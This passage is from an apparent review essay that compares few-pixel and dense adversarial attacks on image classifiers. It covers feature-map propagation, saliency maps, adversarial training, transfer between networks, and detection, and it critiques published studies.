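$F_{i,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ for the original image, $F'_{i,k}$ is the one for the altered image, and $n_i$ is the number of filters. The first version keeps the largest disturbance at each position and the second averages over the filters. (The 2019 preprint leaves out the absolute values.)

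In one successful attack, changing one pixel made the network label a picture "automobile". The disturbance began as a small spot and spread as it moved through the layers. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map, and in places it was nearly as large as the highest value in the original map. The averaged disturbance stayed at about the same level throughout and was concentrated in some filters.

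Some spreading is unavoidable. With filters three positions wide, one pixel can affect a 3 by 3 square after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 21 by 21 after ten, and the area grows faster if some layers shrink the feature map. The propagation map measures how much the pixel actually affects the positions it can reach.

Croce and Hein saw the same growth in a different CIFAR-10 network, with eight convolutional layers. Their few-pixel attack changed an average of 0.21% of the input values, or about two pixels, which altered the output of 19.45% of the units in the last hidden layer. The changes also became larger with depth. Every unit in the last hidden layer receives input from the whole image, so ReLU probably set most of the unaffected units to zero both before and after the attack.

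### Failed attacks spread too

Vargas and Su attacked 1,000 images and compared the 318 successes with the 682 failures. The average disturbance in each layer was too similar to tell the two groups apart. The preprint also maps the average failed attack, and the only visible difference is that failed changes tended to lie further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly.

They also moved the altered pixel in some images to a position where it no longer changed the label. In a picture of a cat, the disturbance had almost vanished by the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it was at least as strong as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%. In a picture of an airplane, it was strong too, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

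Confidence near 100% is a poor measure of a pixel's effect, which makes the airplane result less surprising. If only one other class has a noticeable probability, the margin is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the confidence in the true class. A fall from 99% to 52% lowers the margin from 4.6 to 0.1. A fall from 99.99%, which rounds to 100%, to 99% lowers it by about as much, from 9.2 to 4.6. The airplane picture may therefore have lost as much margin as the horse picture, but started further from the decision boundary.

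Strong disturbances can also fail because they point in a harmless direction. If $h$ is the activity that feeds the output layer, and $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the output weights for the true class and its strongest rival, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m=(w_y-w_j)^\top\Delta h.$$

Suppose $h$ has two units and both entries of $w_y-w_j$ are 1. Lowering both units by 2 lowers the margin by 4, while lowering one by 2 and raising the other by 2 leaves the margin unchanged. A propagation map looks the same in both cases because it discards the signs. Propagation maps show that one pixel can strongly influence the deep layers of the network, but they can't explain why changing one pixel succeeds and changing another fails.

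### Weak spots larger than one pixel

Vargas and Su next tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. For each successful attack in their run on 5,000 images, they applied the same pixel change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, chosen at random, and separately to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Success after moving the change to a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
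| Success after moving the change to an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Moving a one-pixel attack to an adjacent pixel worked about ten times as often as moving it to a random one on ResNet, and about seven times as often on LeNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable part of the network is a receptive field rather than a single pixel or neuron. Moving the change by one pixel moves its pattern in the first layer by one position, so it still reaches most of the deeper units that the original change reached.

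This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate receptive fields. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours and belong to the same object, so a network without convolutions might also be vulnerable at adjacent pixels. LeNet and ResNet have very different receptive fields, yet their rates in the last row are nearly equal, which fits an explanation based on photographs at least as well as one based on receptive fields. The attack failed at two thirds of the adjacent pixels, so exact position still matters.

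Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, mapped these weak spots directly. The usual evolutionary search converges on one or two of the most damaging pixels. Ten separate runs on CIFAR-10 found an average of only 1.3 to 2.7 successful pixels per vulnerable image, depending on the network. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided each candidate's score by a measure of crowding:

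$$F'_i=\frac{F_i}{\sum_j \text{sh}(d_{ij})},\qquad \text{sh}(d)=\max(0,\,1-d/4),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$. A candidate with a score of 0.9 and two others at distances of 1 and 2 has a crowding total of $1+0.75+0.5=2.25$, so its score falls to 0.4. An isolated candidate with a score of 0.5 now ranks above it, which keeps the search spread out.

This search found an average of 37 to 42 pixels per vulnerable image that could each change the label alone. That is about 4% of a CIFAR-10 image, close to the 3.1% success rate of random positions on ResNet in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues let each pixel have its own colour, and a search with 200 candidates can miss some vulnerable pixels.

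Vulnerable pixels were often outside the object. On a ResNet-18, 61% of vulnerable images had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background, and 29% of all vulnerable pixels were there. Changing a background pixel lowered confidence in the true class by 58 percentage points on average, compared with 74 for a pixel on the object. Vulnerable background pixels were especially common in pictures of planes, birds and ships. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to repetitive backgrounds in the training data; for example, 90% of the ship pictures they sampled contained sea.

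Different networks mostly had different weak spots. When two networks were both vulnerable on the same image, their vulnerable regions overlapped by only 5% to 8%. Two 40-pixel regions placed at random would overlap by about 2% to 4%, depending on how one counts. By contrast, Crawford and colleagues found that dense attacks at the usual budget nearly always affect other networks too. This difference suggests that one-pixel attacks rely more on quirks of the individual network. But two networks could respond to the same pattern and be sensitive to different pixels within it, so a better test would apply one network's successful pixel changes to the other.

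### Saliency maps of the two attacks

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences a chosen class. Kotyan and Vargas compute it from the gradient of the network's output $g_C$ for class $C$, taking the largest value over the three colours $c$ of each pixel:

$$SM_C=\max_c \frac{\partial g_C}{\partial x_c}.$$

They also use Grad-CAM, which works with the feature maps of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In its usual form, the map for class $C$ is

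$$AM_C=\sum_k \bar g_{C,k}\,F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is feature map $k$ and $\bar g_{C,k}$ is the average rate at which the output for class $C$ rises with the values in that map. The result is a coarse picture of which areas of the image support the class. Kotyan and Vargas call the highlighted areas the network's "attention", which here means only that the values in these maps are high.

The comparison covers a few-pixel attack and PGD on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with Grad-CAM computed at the last convolutional layer. The table summarises the results.

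| Map | After the few-pixel attack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, true class | Nearly unchanged | Spread out around the original area |
| Saliency, wrong class | Shifted to the changed pixels | Spread out around the original area |
| Grad-CAM, true class | Nearly unchanged | Strongly distorted |
| Grad-CAM, wrong class | Shifted towards or away from the changed pixels | Moved close to the area that had supported the true class |

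The few-pixel attack seems to have added a competing source of evidence and left the original evidence in place. PGD seems to have weakened the evidence for the true class and made the same part of the image support the wrong one.

Kotyan and Vargas were testing the conflicting saliency hypothesis, which Vargas and Su had proposed. Under this hypothesis, an adversarial change causes an error by disturbing the saliency map enough to draw the network's response away from the evidence for the true class. Vargas and Su compare this to a magician who directs the audience's eyes to one hand while doing the trick with the other.

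Both attacks disturbed the maps, which Kotyan and Vargas regard as support for the hypothesis. They also conclude that each attack distorts the maps differently, and suggest that this is why some defences stop one attack but not another. Conflicting saliency could therefore be common to both attacks, but these results are not evidence that both work through the same features.

The hypothesis is also too vague to explain much. It doesn't specify how large a disturbance must be to cause an error, or whether the disturbance causes the error or is a by-product. Failed attacks would be a useful control, as they were for propagation maps, but Kotyan and Vargas compared the original images only with successful adversarial ones.

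### How far to trust the maps

The evidence comes from one network and one set of small images. Each figure in the published version shows three examples of the few-pixel attack and two of PGD. Kotyan and Vargas judged these examples by eye and did not measure how much the maps had changed.

Some of the differences would appear whatever the attacks did. Maps for the predicted class compare the true class before the attack with the wrong class after it, and two classes usually have different maps even on the same image. Comparisons that hold the class fixed are more informative.

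Kotyan and Vargas also noticed that one class's Grad-CAM map sometimes shifted away from a changed pixel while another's shifted toward it, and inferred that the network had learned complementary features. But they define the network's output as class probabilities, which add up to 1. If they computed the gradients from those probabilities, the gradients for all classes sum to zero at every point. An increase in one class's map would then require a decrease in others at the same place, whether or not the network had learned complementary features.

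The saliency maps also do not show the true gradient. Kotyan and Vargas computed them by guided backpropagation, which passes a gradient back through a ReLU only if the unit is active and the gradient is positive. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, one that raises the "ship" score at a rate of 3 and one that lowers it at the same rate. The true gradient is 0, but guided backpropagation drops the negative path and gives 3.

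A method that drops negative paths is poorly suited to showing how a pixel counts against a class, which could be why the true class's saliency map looked nearly unchanged after a few-pixel attack. The Grad-CAM maps are consistent with that finding, and dropping negative paths affects them less because few ReLUs lie between the last convolutional layer and the output.

The two attacks also differed in when they stopped. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, while a few-pixel search may stop soon after the change, when the true class is still a close second. A nearly intact map for the true class might therefore mean only that the few-pixel attack barely succeeded. To rule this out, an experimenter could compare attacked images with equal margins between the predicted class and the true class.

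The few-pixel attack was also black-box, whereas PGD was white-box. The choice of search algorithm can change a perturbation even when the limit is almost the same. Duhme and colleagues compared an L1 attack with a different algorithm run at $p=1.01$. On normally trained networks, the L1 attack usually changed more values, and its changes were more concentrated on the salient parts of the object.

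Even two dense white-box attacks can affect the network differently. Gorton and Lewis found that the number of active dictionary entries differed between PGD and the one-step attack, but only in the last stage of the network. In earlier layers, both attacks raised the number by similar factors, about 1.1 to 1.4. If two dense attacks can differ this much, a difference between PGD and a few-pixel search is weak evidence that the few-pixel attack's sparsity is responsible.

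*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ResNet-18 networks trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 had sparser input gradients. The effect grew with the training budget, but was present even at small budgets that hardly affected accuracy. Neither training against L2 attacks nor weight decay, a penalty on large weights, increased sparsity. The diffuse maps that Kotyan and Vargas saw after PGD might look different on a network with sparser gradients.

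A dense change could also spread out a saliency map without using different features. The gradient depends on which ReLUs are on. Changing every pixel can switch ReLUs throughout the early layers, while changing one pixel can switch only those whose receptive fields contain it. The maps would then differ near the input even if both attacks activated the same feature deeper in the network.

### Hiding one class and imitating another

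Several researchers have sorted the parts of a perturbation by what they do to the output. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided each adversarial image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, restored the original pixels in one square at a time, and ran the network again. They recorded how much the true class's logit rose, $d_0$, and how much the target class's logit fell, $d_t$, and computed

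$$r=\log_2\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

If restoring a square raises the true logit by 0.5 and lowers the target logit by 2, then $r=2$, and the perturbation in that square worked mainly by promoting the target class. Xu and colleagues call a square promotion-dominated if $r$ is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced otherwise. The method measures each square's effect by running the network, so it avoids the errors of estimating that effect from gradients.

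They applied it to 5,000 adversarial images from ImageNet, using two networks and four attacks. The attacks ranged from a many-step sign method, which changes every pixel, to a structured attack that concentrates changes in a few areas. The size of the change in a square was related to its effect most closely for the structured attack and least closely for the sign method. The structured attack's changes also fell most often on areas that an activation map marked as important for the true or the target class. None of the four was a few-pixel attack with no limit on the strength of its changes.

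Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, found the same two roles in much sparser changes. In one example, a VGG-16 network mistook a candle for toilet tissue. Some of the changed pixels, which Lin and colleagues call obscuring noise, covered the wick, which Grad-CAM had marked as important for "candle". Others, which they call leading noise, lay within a shape resembling a roll of toilet tissue. In a second example, a ResNet-50 mistook a canoe for a wing. Xu and colleagues had defined equivalent categories six years earlier and measured them on far more images, although Lin and colleagues describe themselves as the first to explain adversarial changes in this way.

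Any attack that pushes the margin below zero must lower the true class's logit (obscuring), raise another class's (leading), or do both, so finding both roles in dense and sparse attacks is not evidence of a shared mechanism. It is more useful to compare which role dominates in each attack. In Kotyan and Vargas's maps, few-pixel attacks seem mainly to lead, while PGD seems to both obscure and lead, but in the candle example a sparse attack also does both.

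Lin and colleagues' attack is more informative because it starts from a dense change of up to 4/255 per value, learns which of those changes to keep, and enlarges them within the limits on brightness. On ImageNet, it fooled a VGG-16 on every image by changing an average of 57 of the 150,528 values. For a picture of a panda, the dense attack changed 150,523 values and the sparse version only four. Lin and colleagues made both changes using VGG-16, then tested them on a second network, VGG-19, which labelled both images "mink", with 98.6% and 97.9% confidence.

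In this case, a sparse remnant of a dense change was enough to make another network choose the same wrong class, as one would expect if both changes used the same evidence. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, and the sparse search began from the dense solution. A few-pixel search that starts from scratch might find something else.

Concentrated changes might also use more recognisable patterns than faint ones. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that changes groups of adjacent pixels, and describes the result as replacing key regions of the original class with robust features of the target class. If that is right, such attacks rely partly on different features from a dense attack that exploits fragile ones.

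### Comparing the attacks layer by layer

A fairer comparison would put both attacks through the same measurement at every layer. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, provide a suitable one, which they developed for detecting adversarial images. For layer $k$ with $D_k$ units and activity $z_k$, they compute

$$d_k=\frac{\lVert z_k(x')-z_k(x)\rVert_2^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k},$$

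leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero. $d_k$ is the average squared disturbance per unit, and $A_k$ is its growth from one layer to the next. If $d_k$ takes the values 1, 1.2, 6 and 7 in successive layers, the growth factors are 1.2, 5 and 1.17, and the largest accounts for 68% of their sum.

Yun and colleagues measured how much the disturbance from harmless image transformations grows at each step of the network, and set an upper limit based on this growth. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, an average of 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed images. In attacked images, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the total on average. The disturbance therefore tends to jump at a few layers instead of growing steadily.

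Published work from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include a direct comparison of few-pixel and all-pixel attacks by this method, although the measure is well suited to one. Changing one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white moves the image almost the same Euclidean distance as shifting every value by 8/255, so any later difference between the two attacks would come from how the network processes them.

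An experimenter could aim both attacks at the same wrong class, stop them at the same margin, and record the layer where each disturbance grows sharply and the direction it takes. Similar directions in the final layer would be weak evidence of a shared pathway, because both attacks have to move that layer's activity towards the same class. Similar directions in earlier layers would be much better evidence, provided that failed pixel changes to the same images matched the all-pixel attack less closely.

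## Whether defending against one kind protects against the other

If removing one weakness from a network also removes the other, the two may have a common cause. Kotyan and Vargas tested three defences, each applied to a ResNet, in their comparison of few-pixel and all-pixel attacks. One was adversarial training on all-pixel PGD examples. The other two alter the image. Feature squeezing removes fine detail, such as small colour differences, and total variance minimisation rebuilds a smoother version of the image. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images per network.

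| Network | Accuracy without attack | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 1 step, all pixels | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 92.67% | 12% | 73% | 85% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
| Adversarial training | 87.11% | 22% | 66% | 86% | 3% | 25% | 57% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17% | 69% | 78% | 26% | 66% | 74% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
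| CapsNet, no defence | 79.03% | 21% | 49% | 57% | 13% | 72% | 97% |

At a budget of 10, few-pixel attacks succeeded more often than dense attacks against the adversarially trained network (86% versus 57%), but less often against CapsNet (57% versus 97%). Kotyan and Vargas attribute the first result to the training examples, which were all dense. The few-pixel figure for CapsNet is less certain, because ten-pixel success ranged from 41% to 63% depending on the search method and the sample of images.

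Total variance minimisation is the only defence here that greatly reduced both success rates, but it left the classifier getting fewer than half of the unmodified images right. Even so, about 36% of all images stayed correct under the ten-pixel attack, compared with 12% for the adversarially trained network. The images that such a poor classifier gets right may simply be the easy ones. The measurements are also noisy. In this row, one pixel fooled the network on 16% of images and three pixels on only 12%, although a three-pixel attack can make any change that a one-pixel attack can.

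Kotyan and Vargas emphasise the differences between the two attacks, but their data also contain a striking agreement. They raised the budgets as far as 127 and computed an area for each undefended network which, divided by the 100 images, is roughly the mean budget needed to fool it:

| Network | Mean pixels needed | Mean brightness steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| WideResNet | 4.3 | 1.4 |
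| Network in Network | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| ResNet | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| DenseNet | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| All Convolutional Network | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| CapsNet | 24.9 | 4.0 |

Apart from CapsNet, the networks rank in the same order of robustness against both attacks. Two unrelated rankings of six networks would match exactly one time in 720, so whatever makes one of these convolutional designs more robust than another seems to help against both attacks. However, both attacks used the same kind of search, so a network that is merely hard to search would also look robust to both. Birds and cats were also easier to attack than frogs and trucks with both methods.

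### How much dense training helps against changed pixels

The evolutionary search in these experiments is weak by current standards, so the results probably understate the benefit of dense training. The stronger attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.1% robust accuracy at ten pixels, but five networks trained against L-infinity changes kept between 3.1% and 8.5% even at 20 pixels. Most of the defended networks had a different design from the ordinary one, so dense training may not account for the whole difference.

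Zhong and Liu compared many kinds of training at a budget of 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | Networks | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity changes of 8/255 | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Against L2 changes of 0.5 | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
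| Against L1 changes of 12 | 2 | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% |
| Against few-pixel changes found by PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5% and 90.0% | 2.4% and 4.5% |
| Against few-pixel changes found by Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5% and 89.8% | 36.2% and 61.7% |

Training against L1 changes helped most among the methods that didn't use few-pixel attacks. Zhong and Liu point out that the L1 limit is the closest convex substitute for a pixel count, and that L1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes.

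Dense training gives some protection against few-pixel attacks, but this table barely shows it because 20 pixels is a harsh test. Under the newest attack, an ordinary network's accuracy falls to 6.0% at five pixels, about the same as the dense-trained networks' accuracy at 20. An attacker therefore needs about four times as many pixels to lower a dense-trained network's accuracy that far.

Modas found a smaller gain by the same kind of measure. SparseFool changed a median of 13 pixels to fool a ResNet-18, and 25 after the network was trained against dense changes of 8/255. Modas still concluded that the two kinds of robustness are more or less mutually exclusive and that the attacks exploit different image features, partly because SparseFool continued to succeed on every image. But SparseFool can change as many pixels as it needs to flip the label, so its success rate would hardly show a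 partial defence. The near-doubling of the pixel count is better evidence, and it suggests that training against dense changes also gives some protection against sparse ones.

The gain is less clear on ImageNet. At 20 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports 17.2% robust accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 20.3% and 16.9% for two trained against dense changes. At 100 pixels, the figures are 0.9%, 3.0% and 3.4%. Networks trained this way usually classify fewer unmodified images correctly, so equal robust accuracy would mean that the attack fooled a smaller share of the images they originally got right. An XCiT trained against dense changes reached a much higher 44.6% at 20 pixels, but without an ordinary XCiT for comparison, it is unclear whether the training or the design explains the difference.

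The two budgets also have to be comparable to judge how incomplete the protection is. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, changing about 19 pixels does as much damage as a dense change of 8/255. Defended networks keep about 53% robust accuracy on average against that dense change but only around 6% against 20 pixels. If the estimate is roughly right, dense training protects much better against dense changes than against equally harmful sparse ones. If real gradients are more uneven than a bell curve, 20 pixels is the larger budget, and the part of the gap that comes from this difference isn't evidence about causes.

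The PGD₀ row is the most useful one for interpreting these results. Its two networks trained on few-pixel changes, yet they resisted a strong few-pixel attack no better than networks trained on dense changes. Since the training and test attacks were both few-pixel attacks, this failure doesn't show that they have different causes. The training attack was too weak, and the same could be true of any other training method that fails to protect.

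Moving the pixels also weakens protection. Zhong and Liu took the network with 61.7% robust accuracy against 20 scattered pixels and attacked it with square patches instead:

| Training | Two 3 by 3 patches | One 5 by 5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Against scattered pixels | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Against patches of the tested size | 72.3% | 55.9% |

A 5 by 5 patch has only five more pixels than the scattered attack, but robust accuracy against the patch was less than half as high. If defending against one sparse attack protects this incompletely against another, incomplete protection between sparse and dense attacks is weak evidence that the two kinds work in fundamentally different ways.

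### Training against concentrated changes, and against both kinds

Zhong and Liu's main experiments don't test the opposite direction, whether training on few-pixel changes protects a network against a dense attack. The nearest evidence comes from Tramèr and Boneh, who trained CIFAR-10 networks against L1 changes with a total of 2000/255 (about 7.8), enough to turn two or three pixels from black to white. Under a dense attack of 4/255, the L1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a network trained on that attack and 0.0% for an ordinary network. L1 training therefore gave about three quarters of the protection of direct training.

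Protection was much weaker in the other direction. When the attacker could choose the more harmful of the two attacks for each image, the L1-trained network kept 53.1% and the dense-trained one only 16.4%.

L1 attacks can spread their total change over many values, and the capped attacks described earlier showed that this usually weakens them only a little on ordinary networks. An L1-trained network may therefore have been trained on many changes that were between sparse and dense, so it would be rash to infer from such networks that training on few-pixel changes also protects against dense ones.

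Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on both attacks at once. Their "max" strategy uses whichever attack raises the loss more on each image, and their "avg" strategy uses both. If defending against one attack didn't weaken the defence against the other, a single network could match the two specialised networks and reach 66.2% accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging attack. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%.

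A loss of five points is far from the impossibility that Tramèr and Boneh proved for their artificial task. But the jointly trained networks classified every attacked training image correctly and did much worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training images because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks.

The two attacks largely succeeded on the same images. The network trained with the max strategy had an average robust accuracy of 64.1% across the two attacks, and it resisted both on 61.1% of images, so only about 6% of images were vulnerable to exactly one attack. Kotyan and Vargas had found about 17% on an ordinary ResNet, with different attacks and larger budgets. Tramèr and Boneh take the overlap as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

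Joint training went much worse on MNIST. Separate networks could resist L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks well, but one trained on all three managed only about 50% against the worst of them. The reason is partly gradient masking, and it shows how a network can block dense changes without becoming safe from large ones. Tramèr and Boneh looked inside the dense-trained network and found that its first layer had learned thresholds of the form

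$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(\alpha(x-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the dense budget, here 0.3, and $\alpha$ is positive. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. With $\alpha=1$, raising a black pixel by 0.3 leaves $z$ at 0, so the dense attack has no effect. Raising it to full brightness makes $z$ equal to 0.7. The gradient at the starting point is zero, so gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks can't see that a larger change would work, and the network seems more robust than it is.

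Training had flattened the beginning of the curve for each pixel's effect, introduced earlier, and left the rest unchanged. Such a repair stops only the dense attack, even if both attacks exploited the same faulty response. CIFAR-10's photographs have fewer pixels at exactly zero, so thresholds are less likely to be the main reason for the results on that dataset.

### Why it is harder to train against few-pixel attacks

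Developers often save time in adversarial training by using a one-step attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that this fails badly for few-pixel attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step Sparse-PGD had 0.0% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% for one trained on 20 steps. Also penalising the network for changing its prediction under attack raised these figures to 31.0% with one step and 61.7% with 20 steps.

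The failure is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the attack used in training but not a stronger one. In training on dense changes, earlier researchers had traced catastrophic overfitting to changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues checked this for sparse changes by scaling the one-step change up from nothing to its full strength:

| Share of the one-step change applied | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
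|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

No scaling of the one-step attack brought accuracy close to the 0.0% that sparse-AutoAttack reached on the same network. Sparse-AutoAttack also made very different changes from the one-step attack. The one-step attack had therefore picked the wrong pixels. The network was more accurate on fully attacked images than on unmodified ones, perhaps because it had learned to identify the label from the attack's coloured dots.

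Choosing pixels also makes the training loss more jagged. When the developer adjusts the weights slightly, the most harmful change to an image may jump to a different set of pixels, and the gradient used for training jumps with it. Zhong and colleagues bound the part of this jump that doesn't shrink with the size of the weight adjustment by

$$L_{\theta x}\,\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert+4L_\theta.$$

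Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the most harmful changes before and after the adjustment. $L_\theta$ limits how fast the logits can change with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast the logits' gradients with respect to the weights can change with the image. Two dense changes of at most 8/255 can differ by at most about 3.5 in Euclidean distance. Two changes to 120 pixels, the budget Zhong and Liu used in training, can differ by up to 26.8 because they may have no pixels in common.

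Measurements consistently showed a more jagged loss surface in sparse training than in training against L1, L2 or L-infinity changes, even when the sparse changes were limited to a single pixel. Distance between changes can't alone explain the single-pixel result, because two one-pixel changes are at most 2.4 apart in Euclidean distance, and two dense changes can be farther apart. How abruptly the network responds to a full pixel change presumably matters too.

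Zhong and colleagues solved most of the problem by smoothing the loss. They replaced the fixed labels with softer targets based partly on the network's own predictions, balanced the loss on attacked images against the loss on unmodified ones, and added random noise to the training data. One-step training then reached 63.0% in 50 minutes. Twenty-step training with the same changes reached 65.5% but took more than five hours.

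Depending on the details of one-step training, the same network design trained against the same kind of attack can have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0.0% to 63.0%. A poor result for dense training against pixel attacks, or for sparse training against dense attacks, may therefore reflect those details rather than a failure of protection to transfer.

Even 20 steps alone did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. Zhong and Liu's training also stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, and without this early stopping, Zhong and colleagues saw the overfitting return.

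### Discarding extreme evidence

Some theorists have designed classifiers to resist few-pixel changes, and these make it easier to think about causes because how they work is fully known. *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) starts from a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who can set one input to an extreme value can control the whole sum. The remedy is truncation, which *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines as removing the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest products before adding up the rest.

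Suppose seven products are 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, −0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and a positive sum gives the right answer. With $k=1$, the truncated sum leaves out the largest product, 0.6, and the smallest, −0.1.

| Input | Plain sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| One product changed from 0.5 to −5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |
| Every product lowered by 0.35 | −0.45 | −0.25 |

Truncation stops the sparse attack but not the dense one, even though both attacks worked in the same way on the plain classifier, by lowering one weighted sum. A defence can therefore stop one attack without stopping another that shares its mechanism, because it acts on the form of the change (a few extreme values) and does not change the underlying sensitivity.

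The 2021 paper combines truncation with a filtering step that drops inputs which do more harm than good under attack. If each input is the average value for its class plus normally distributed noise, the classifier's error under attack approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve as the number of inputs grows. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for truncation combined with adversarial training, when the noise in different inputs is independent.

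*Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the result beyond normally distributed noise. Its lower bound on the error comes from an attacker who alters inputs so that the two classes look almost the same. The best achievable error changes abruptly as the attacker's budget increases.

These theorems suit problems where the evidence is spread over many inputs and no single input is essential. They fit less well when one input carries most of the evidence, as in the task behind Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem. There, truncation would discard the strong input and leave the weak ones, which a dense change can reverse.

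### Whether the changes fool other networks

If few-pixel and all-pixel attacks exploit the same features, and different networks learn those features, both kinds of adversarial image should also fool networks they weren't made for. Kotyan and Vargas tested their images on other networks and found that most of the earlier differences between the two attacks disappeared. Few-pixel images still transferred somewhat less often than most all-pixel images, which they took to mean that pixel positions are more specific to each network.

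An adversarial image transferred from another network requires no search on the new one. A network could therefore seem resistant to an attack partly because its adversarial examples are hard to find by searching, rather than because few exist. This may be true of CapsNet's resistance to changed pixels.

Modas found low transfer rates for sparse changes. When SparseFool images made for one of three ImageNet networks were tested on another, they fooled it between 8.2% and 28.2% of the time. The changes clustered on similar parts of the picture for all three networks, such as an animal's head, but in different arrangements. According to Modas, dense changes rely more on directions that networks share.

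Zhong and Liu measured higher rates on CIFAR-10, using 20-pixel attacks on two designs:

| Attack | Made on VGG11, tested on ResNet-18 | Made on ResNet-18, tested on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 40.0% | 56.7% |

With the same number of pixels, the gradient-based attack transferred much better than random search, so the algorithm affects transfer independently of sparsity. The size of the change probably matters too. SparseFool is designed to change as few pixels as possible, whereas 20 pixels is far more than most ordinary CIFAR-10 networks can withstand. Crawford and colleagues found the same pattern among dense attacks. Changes that barely fooled the original network often had little effect on others, while larger changes nearly always affected them.

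Low transfer for a minimal sparse attack is therefore poor evidence that sparse attacks exploit quirks specific to one network. A fair comparison would push few-pixel and all-pixel adversarial images equally far past the first network's decision boundary before testing them on a second network.

### One detector for both

The detector in *USAD* catches both kinds of attack, which might seem to favour a common mechanism. It tests images in batches rather than individually, using two measurements of activity in the classifier's next-to-last layer to check whether a batch could have come from the same source as a reference set of clean images.

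The first measurement is how widely the activity varies from image to image. If $V_{\text{clean}}$ and $V_{\text{query}}$ are the spreads of the two sets, the detector computes

$$(V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{query}})^2.$$

For the second, it adds random noise to each image many times and records how the activity changes. It combines the two results, then repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images together to find how large a difference could arise by chance.

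On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the detector flagged every batch of ten images attacked by PGD at 4/255. It is less sensitive when attacks are rare, and flagged batches of 50 images only 35% of the time when 80% of the images were clean. An attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it reduced detection to 81.8% for batches of ten, but detection was still nearly 100% with larger batches.

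*USAD* learns what clean images look like and reacts to departures from them, rather than learning what a dense attack looks like and then recognising a sparse one. It also reacts to some harmless departures, such as a change in the source of the pictures. Because the first measurement squares the difference, it hides the direction. If clean images have a spread of 0.5, an attack that raises it to 0.7 and one that lowers it to 0.3 both score 0.04, even though they change the network's activity in opposite ways.

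A sharper test would be to train a detector only on all-pixel adversarial images, then try it on few-pixel ones. The controls would be images with the same number of pixels randomly recoloured that didn't fool the classifier. If the detector flagged the few-pixel adversarial images but not the controls, the two attacks would have to produce some common feature that the controls lack.
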